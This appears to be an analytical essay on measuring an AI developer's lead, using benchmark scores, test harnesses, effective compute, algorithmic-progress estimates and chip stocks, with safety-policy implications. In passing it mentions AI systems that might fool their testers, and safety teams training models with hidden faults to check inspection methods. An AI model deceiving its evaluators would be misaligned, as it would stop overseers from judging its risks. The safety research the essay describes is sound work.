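The last two rows differ because they use different versions of the index. Fable 5.1 was 4.5 points ahead in the version OpenAI quoted, and the models tied in the one Artificial Analysis used on 9 September. Artificial Analysis has also listed Astra at 57. Subtracting a rival's score in one version from the leader's score in another would give a meaningless number. Although the models tied, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so OpenAI's model could attempt more than twice as many tasks on a fixed budget.

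Neither company had a clear general lead. OpenAI's two-point lead on Epoch's index corresponds to about seven weeks of progress, but Epoch's uncertainty about a single model's score can be several times that size, so nobody could responsibly plan a pause around such a lead.

The order also kept changing. According to Zvi's *AI #192*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a new edition of the Artificial Analysis index in October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, and set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Zvi's *AI #195* puts it level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Among the American companies, at least, a lead in released models lasted weeks.

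### One model, two scores

How testers connect a model to a test can affect the score as much as which model they test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores under two set-ups, published on the same day. The Standard set-up gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% with it, at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, which is 34 points above its best Standard result.

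ARC Prize recommends the Standard set-up for comparing companies. But the most widely spread figures were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the Standard set-up. TNW had itself repeated the comparison at launch. With both models on the Standard set-up, the gap is 55 points, not 92. Sol would presumably have gained from better settings too, since OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled scores.

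The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do, because OpenAI will use its own model with its own features switched on. But to measure a lead, a developer also needs its rival's best score, and the developer has had much more practice getting good results from its own system. As a result, a leader tends to overestimate the gap.

Launch announcements still often compare models under mismatched conditions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which another model had substituted for Fable. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

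### Why a gap can seem to close

A test is saturated when leading models score close to its maximum, which leaves the leader little room to pull ahead. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated for Astra under the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all reasoning-effort settings. On the Standard set-up, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

OpenAI's tests of attacks on software show how much a test can understate a model's lead once that model reaches the maximum score. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's score went from less than 1.3 times Sol's to about seven times. OpenAI built the new version partly because the models might have seen the older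 flaws in training, so memorized answers may account for some of the change.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out mathematically which measures must show a gap closing. They imagine a leader that spends exponentially more on training and a follower whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year for the follower and by a larger factor *b* for the leader. If *P* is the score that a given amount of effective compute produces and both start from *C*₀, the gap after *t* years is

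P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If the score has a ceiling, the gap usually widens at first but eventually shrinks to zero, however much the leader outspends the follower, because the leader's score levels off near the ceiling while the follower's keeps rising. If the score has no ceiling, the gap persists unless the score grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Success rates and time horizons behave differently for this reason, even when they describe the same models. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The model succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the longest task it can complete with probability *q* has

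n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and can go on doubling it, but no success rate can rise above 100%.

In an example that applies the formula to invented error rates, the leader's failure rate per step falls from 0.25% to 0.0625%, and the follower's falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| Measure | Gap at the start | Gap later |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 277 steps against 69 | 1,109 steps against 138 |
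| Success rate on 10-step tasks | 7 points | 4 points |
| Success rate on 100-step tasks | 41 points | 33 points |
| Success rate on 1,000-step tasks | 8 points | 53 points |

The leader's horizon grows from four to eight times the follower's, yet anyone testing with 10-step or 100-step tasks would report that the follower was catching up. Fogelson and colleagues did a similar exercise, comparing METR's real frontier trend with an imaginary follower that matched it at GPT-4 and then improved more slowly. They call the results stylized estimates rather than forecasts.

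Which measure of the lead to trust depends on what the model is used for. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so she will eventually see little difference between the leader's model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs and will keep preferring the leader's. Similarly, if a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably do one fixed thing, a follower that reaches that level has closed the gap that matters for safety, even if the gap between their horizons is still growing.

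Their model fits a leader and a small developer with a fixed budget better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both increasing their spending. It also describes the very long run, so a gap that must eventually vanish could still be growing throughout the years in which a leader might want to use it.

Arena's ratings have no fixed ceiling, so a ceiling cannot explain why the gaps between its models narrowed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied ratings for 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, concentrating on eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%.

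Some of this narrowing could come just from the field getting larger, because the tenth-best of a large field is usually closer to the best than the tenth-best of a small one. Companies also release several models each, so Raman and colleagues counted developers too, and found that the number within 100 points of the leader had grown 2.4 times. That is better evidence of a tighter field, but the count doesn't measure how far the second-best developer is behind the best, which a leader considering a pause needs to know.

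The study also includes a theoretical model of how developers could catch up. In it, developers divide their investment among skills to win as many comparisons as possible. Their scores converge if further investment brings diminishing returns and they put enough effort into the skills where they trail. In the data, a 10-point larger gap in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the developer's next release. This estimate adjusts for each developer's usual progress in the category and for general progress that quarter, so it doesn't mean that a release closes half the gap. The pattern appeared for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. The effect was largest among weaker models, so it may be a poor guide to the race between the top two.

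Developers nevertheless kept some of their particular strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above what its overall strength would predict in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were consistently weaker in the English category than their overall strength implied. The quarters are not entirely independent observations, because the same model can remain a developer's best for more than one quarter, but 29 is far more than chance would produce if they were. The overall gap can therefore shrink while a large gap remains in a particular field.

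### What a combined index can and can't fix

Relying on a single test makes most of these problems worse. When two models both score 98% on an easy benchmark, that result does little to change the gap between them on Epoch's index, and their scores depend on the harder benchmarks. An odd set-up on one test also affects the index less. The index has no fixed maximum, and Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which a score of this kind rose in line with the logarithm of training compute. By their criterion, such a score can show a lasting gap.

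That makes a combined index the best single number for comparing two developers' released models, but averaging can hide areas where the leader is behind. Lee's breakdown gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where OpenAI trailed Anthropic by three points despite leading by two overall. A leader worried about one kind of capability would need the separate scores.

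An index also has the limits of the benchmarks it combines. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark, which are also the tasks AI developers can train their models on most effectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of METR's latest tests call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that when models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff found none of them useful.

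Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research, relying largely on OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures support Naam's claim that benchmarks miss a lot, but they also show fast progress, with the completion rate doubling in seven months. They can't be used to measure OpenAI's lead because, as Naam notes, Anthropic has not published similarly detailed data.

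OpenAI has since proposed a measure that doesn't require grading tasks. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others could use it to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a base model is one that has not yet had the later training that makes it useful as an assistant. The measure doesn't depend on a test interface, but it leaves out whatever a developer gains from that later training, including much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. By Fogelson and colleagues' argument, two developers' perplexities would therefore tend to converge even while one developer's systems were learning to do much longer tasks than the other's.

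## The lead as effective compute

Unlike test scores and perplexity, which describe a trained model, effective compute describes what goes into training, so a developer can in principle use it to estimate its lead in models that nobody has finished yet.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For language models, they often estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, multiplies this by the quality of the developer's algorithms:

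effective compute = software × physical compute

In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer that used 10²⁵ operations in 2025 would then have an effective compute of 10²⁶ operations with 2020 software.

Researchers estimate the software factor by measuring how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. If one developer needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score, and another reaches it two years later with 10²⁴, algorithms have become nine times as efficient, or three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early estimate of this kind, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. But the estimate depends on the performance level chosen.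 Better algorithms seem to add little at an easy level, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain almost all of the improvement at a hard level, where early models might have needed an enormous amount.

Effective compute is attractive mainly because it measures hardware and algorithms on one scale. A company can train the same stronger model by buying three times as many chips or by making its algorithms three times as efficient, and effective compute counts the two equally. The scale also has no upper limit, so it can't saturate as a benchmark does.

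Effective compute is also easier to project than a test score. Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into software, operations per dollar and dollars spent. Because the three multiply together, their growth rates add up:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

A forecaster can therefore project each part separately, using budgets and chip orders for the hardware and past trends for the software. Davidson used this method to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, the transition would take eight years, and less once AI systems helped with the research.

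All of this assumes, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts it, that more effective compute means more intelligence. Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out data and training environments, and that it can't predict when an AI system will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. A leader could know that it had six times its rival's effective compute without knowing whether either developer's system could fool its testers.

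### From a ratio to months

If the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and effective compute grows G-fold each year, the lead in months is

12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

If the leader has three times the follower's training compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient, its lead in effective compute is sixfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, contains an illustrative baseline in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and a sixfold lead equals 9.8 months of growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a faster rate for training compute, about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. At that rate, the lead equals 7.9 months if efficiency grows threefold a year (15-fold growth in effective compute) and 6.3 months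 if efficiency grows sixfold (30-fold growth).

If the pace of progress doubled, which in Anthropic's example means 81-fold growth a year, the lead would fall from 9.8 months to 4.9.

The lead in months can also be split between its two sources. At 15-fold growth, the threefold advantage in compute is worth 4.9 months and the twofold advantage in efficiency is worth 3.1. The split matters to the leader because it could lose the efficiency part very quickly. A researcher who changes jobs can take an algorithm to a rival in a week, but the rival would still have to obtain the chips.

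The formula gives the calendar lag when used with the leader's past growth rate, and the catch-up time when used with the follower's own rate. A follower that can't get more compute, but whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, would need almost 20 months to close a sixfold gap.

### How fast algorithms improve

The growth of training compute is fairly well known, but estimates of efficiency growth are much less certain and have risen. In 2023, Davidson thought that software efficiency was roughly doubling each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

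The estimate that other researchers most often start from is the one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They began with a known scaling law, which relates a language model's prediction error L to its size N and its training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended this formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. A model from year Y behaves as though it had N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is the reference year, and its data is scaled in the same way at a separate rate. They fitted this to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year.

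This method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the 2024 study calls that assumption "clearly false" and accepts that it could have greatly distorted the result in either direction. The study also can't show whether any developer leads in algorithms, because its model assumes that none does.

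Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with scores on a different scale. They modelled a score C as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much the score gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

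The result is very sensitive to k, because if models gain little from extra compute, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an efficiency gain of fourfold a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no gain to 50-fold. There were only four models in each family, so it's hard to say which family is atypical.

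The same figures give a rough idea of how fast a follower would improve without more training compute. The best score rose by about 0.55 a year, and better algorithms contributed about 0.3 of that. A follower with a fixed amount of training compute might therefore keep improving at a little over half the usual pace, although Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

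### Catching up is faster

All these researchers wanted to know how much algorithmic progress helps the best models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once one developer has reached it, which is closer to what a leader needs to know.

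For each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the training compute needed to reach a level fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data fell about 60-fold a year. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and was more capable.

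These figures can change how long a compute advantage seems to last. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute, no prospect of more, and equally good algorithms would need 25 months to reach the leader's present level if efficiency tripled each year. It would need ten months at a 16-fold annual gain and less than seven at a 60-fold gain.

MIRI's lines are noisy, though. The slopes for individual levels ranged from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. One reason is that the first model to reach a level may have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and another inefficient model were driving the results.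 When the essay's analysis was rerun without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16.

The commenter's other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind and to reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. The author accepts that the method has serious limits and guesses 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

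The catch-up rate is the right one in principle, because a follower is trying to reach the leader's present level. The median of 16 is the safer figure, because one unusual model can't move it much. It may still be too high for real work if part of the gain appears only on tests.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for converting a ratio to months treats compute and efficiency as independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that they aren't. The paper tried to identify which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

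First they took a small modern language model and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Changing everything together made a 7.9-fold difference, well below the 21.7-fold they got by multiplying the separate effects. From other research, they estimated that the inventions they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. The total gain is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

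Gundlach and colleagues then compared models at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

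If this is right, a developer can't state its efficiency advantage as a single number. An algorithm that doubles the leader's efficiency might do less for a follower with a third of the compute, even if the follower copies it perfectly. The algorithms of a follower short of chips would also improve more slowly, since some apparent algorithmic progress comes from running the same algorithms at larger scales. A lead in compute would therefore last longer than the conversion formula implies.

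But the evidence comes from very small models. Epoch AI notes that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs fewer than 10¹⁷, but the conclusions are about runs of 10²³. The study also can't account for better training data, which Epoch's author credits with much of the recent progress. Developers now filter their data heavily and use AI systems to write more of it, and nobody knows how much those gains depend on scale.

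The table shows how each estimate would affect the sixfold lead if training compute also grew fivefold a year. Epoch's author calculated the yearly rate listed for Gundlach and colleagues. The Epoch row gives the author's own best guess, which includes later stages of training.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Sixfold lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2× | none | 8.9 |
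| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | 7.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 5.5 |
| MIRI (catching up) | 20× | 2–200× | 4.7 |

The central estimates differ by almost a factor of two, and the stated ranges are wider still. At a 200-fold gain, the lead would amount to about three months.

### Differences between developers

A lead in algorithms is a difference between two developers, and an average rate of progress doesn't reveal it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure such differences directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

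ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score and c is training compute. The other terms capture the period in which the model came out (δ), the company that made it (ν), and anything peculiar to that model (ε). Dividing one of these terms by β shows how much extra compute would have had the same effect. For the last period, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5.

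Developers in general therefore needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score in late 2024 than in early 2023. That is a little over threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. But the figure for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, is already slightly higher than that for the last period, so the gain doesn't look like a steady yearly rate.

Mertens and colleagues also found that developers differed in efficiency by up to 61-fold. That figure compares the most efficient of the major developers in the study, Nvidia and Microsoft, with a group of small developers, rather than comparing two leading companies. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. The same formula gives about ten times for OpenAI and nine times for Anthropic, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. One standard error on OpenAI's figure is a factor of 7.5, which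 is equivalent to nine months at 15-fold annual growth. The study is therefore good evidence that private know-how exists, but it provides almost no evidence about which leading company has more of it.

Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for company and period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. A single release is therefore a poor guide to how good a developer's algorithms are.

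Compute contributed most to performance at the frontier. It explained 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute by the study's figures. Better algorithms had a larger effect on small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. This pattern suggests that a leader's algorithms protect its position less than its compute does, and that everyone else can match the capabilities a leader had a year or two ago with much less compute.

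### What one training number leaves out

The study by Mertens and colleagues leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and most published figures for training compute cover only pre-training. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, but that there is too little public data to work out a trend.

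OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Judged by training compute alone, OpenAI would seem to have gone backwards. But on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress. With their average k, a gain of that size takes 28 times as much effective compute, so OpenAI's efficiency would have had to rise more than 28-fold in five months. It seems more likely that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score in a way that the formula doesn't represent well.

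OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain represents a month of algorithmic progress, a year at the same rate would raise efficiency 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million times. The Epoch analysis gives this as an example of a method breaking down. The comparison also shows that in July 2025 xAI could have put five times as much compute as OpenAI into training its best model and still had almost no lead.

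Compute at the time of use is a separate problem, because the same trained model can score far higher when its testers allow it more reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Two developers with equal effective compute could differ in what their systems achieve because one can afford to run them for longer. This difference matters less when the dangerous act is cheap. MIRI's essay cites research in which a working cyber attack cost about $24 of AI use, which almost any attacker could pay. The difference matters much more for a company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers around the clock.

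Distillation makes a follower look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training compute gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but this leaves out the compute used to train the original. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't help developers reach a higher one.

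Even where the formula fits, a leader would struggle to estimate its rival's compute, because companies rarely publish how much they use for training. Mertens and colleagues had to use a website's estimates for many of the large private models, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A commenter on MIRI's essay put it at about 2 × 10²⁶. If compute grows 15-fold a year, the gap between these estimates equals 13 months of growth.

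A rival's efficiency is even harder to find out. An outsider would have to start with the rival's test scores, estimate how much compute a reference algorithm would need to match them, and divide by the compute the rival used. But effective compute is efficiency multiplied by compute, which undoes the division. The result is the capability gap from the test scores in different units, with all the faults of those tests. Effective compute gives a leader new information only if the leader knows something about its rival's chips or methods that doesn't come from the scores.

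### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

A developer knows its own compute and has a fair idea of its efficiency, so effective compute is more useful for tracking its own progress than for measuring its lead. Anthropic once used it to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. According to the changelog in its policy, version 2.0 of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic lengthened the second limit from three months because teams were testing too often to test thoroughly.

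At 15-fold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes just over six months, so the two limits would have come at about the same time. Anthropic presumably needed the six-month limit because improvements after pre-training can make a model much more capable while adding little to its training compute.

The current version of the policy, from July 2026, no longer has the fourfold trigger. The changelog lists no change to the trigger in 2025, so Anthropic probably removed it in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The changelog doesn't include a reason, but Anthropic may have found that a fourfold rise no longer corresponded to any particular change in what its models could do, which would fit the evidence from GPT-5. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that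 an internal one poses significantly greater risks.

The new policy still contains a promise that depends on having a lead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the policy doesn't define "significant" in effective compute or any other unit.

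## The lead as compute stock

A lead in models may be too short-lived to plan around. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that no country should give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears so quickly. People who measure a lead by hardware can accept almost all of this, but they reply that a rival that can copy a model or a training method within months still has to buy or build its own chips, data centres and power supply.

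A stock of compute is slow and expensive to acquire. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost the Chinese company Huawei an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 only in early 2028. Even so, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

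### Why hardware might be the lasting part

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the US and China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Developers need compute to train models, serve customers, and run the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of this research, the number of chips also limits how many of these systems a developer can run. An advantage in compute therefore leads to an advantage in algorithms. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of the performance of the best models fits the essay's claim that chips are the most important ingredient.

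Anthropic attributes the short lag of Chinese models partly to talent, but mainly to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Anthropic thinks the US and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they shut off these sources. It cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and the policies would hold those competitors back. The 12-to-24-month lead is also more of a hope than a forecast. An elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 18 months under the conversion formula for effective compute if only training compute grows, at fivefold a year, but 11 months if better algorithms raise the growth to 15-fold a year. A two-year lead would probably require Chinese developers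 to lose access to American algorithms as well as American chips.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why China can't simply make the chips itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The US has banned TSMC from selling advanced chips to China since 2022. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the US enforces its controls strictly and extends them to key equipment. After that, China's cheap energy and large manufacturing base could put it ahead. A government could therefore rely on the US compute advantage much more safely for a pause in 2028 than for one in 2036.

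The same essay considers whether China could make up for fewer chips with more researchers. The AI Futures Project modelled AI systems making the research workforce a thousand times larger, with each worker as good as the best humans. It found that progress became only 25 times faster, because the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for compute to test their ideas. China might have only two to four times as much talent as the US. The 25-fold figure comes from a model, but OpenAI's budget gives it some support, since the company spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

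### What a leader can do with its chips while it slows down

A leader that stops training stronger models can use its training chips for safety research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, and during that year it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If it moved the research half to safety, its safety researchers would have the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s, more than all of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using. Epoch estimates that a million H100s could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A safety team could use the chips to train many versions of a model with different hidden faults and see which inspection methods find the faults.

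The leader could also run more copies of its AI systems as safety researchers. These copies would face the same waiting times as the researchers in the AI Futures Project's model, so a developer with plenty of chips would get more out of each copy. But extra chips would do little for work that depends on people, such as outside review or deciding whether to trust a result.

Finally, the leader could restart faster. If a training run takes four months on 100,000 chips and the work divides well among chips, it takes about two months on 200,000. A leader with a year of catch-up time could then spend ten months on safety instead of eight. But it would have to keep paying for its chips throughout the pause, and keep buying new ones to stay ahead in hardware.

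### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares the cost of safety rules with America's hardware advantage. It considers fairly light rules that would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

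| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| American compute relative to China's | 10× |
| The same advantage expressed in time | 1–2 years |
| Yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do similar tests | $5 million and $15 million |
| Cost for a large company to replicate their work | $25 million |
| Likely cost of training GPT-6 | $25–75 billion |
| Testing as a share of the training cost | about 0.1% |
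| The share after including staff, complexity and delay | 1% |
| Outside audits and checks on where chips are, the likely next demands | another 1% |
| American advantage after all these rules | about 9.8× |

The figure in the last line is 10 divided by 1.02. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the rules shorten the US lead by only three to six days.

The weakest figure is the 1%, which Alexander got by asking people who work at AI companies. He also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that there are ten such rules instead of one or two. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training and cut the advantage to fivefold. By his conversion, that would use up 30% of the lead, or roughly four to seven months.

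Delay is a bigger problem for this method, because extra chips can't always make up for it. If a law requires a developer to wait a month for an outside audit, the developer loses up to a month however cheap the audit is. A six-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of the one-to-two-year lead that Alexander estimates. His estimate therefore supports the view that America can adopt safety rules of this kind and stay ahead, but it doesn't show that America would stay ahead if it stopped development.

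The estimate also depends on the tenfold advantage lasting. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of how much compute the US and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the US also allowed sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about 2. A decision about exports could affect the lead far more than all the safety rules in his calculation.

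### How large the advantage is

Most estimates use the H100 equivalent as their unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. This lets them combine chips of different makes and ages into one total.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and data on Chinese production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counted who owned the chips at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70%, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

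| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips in each country, 2024 (75% against 15%) | 5× |
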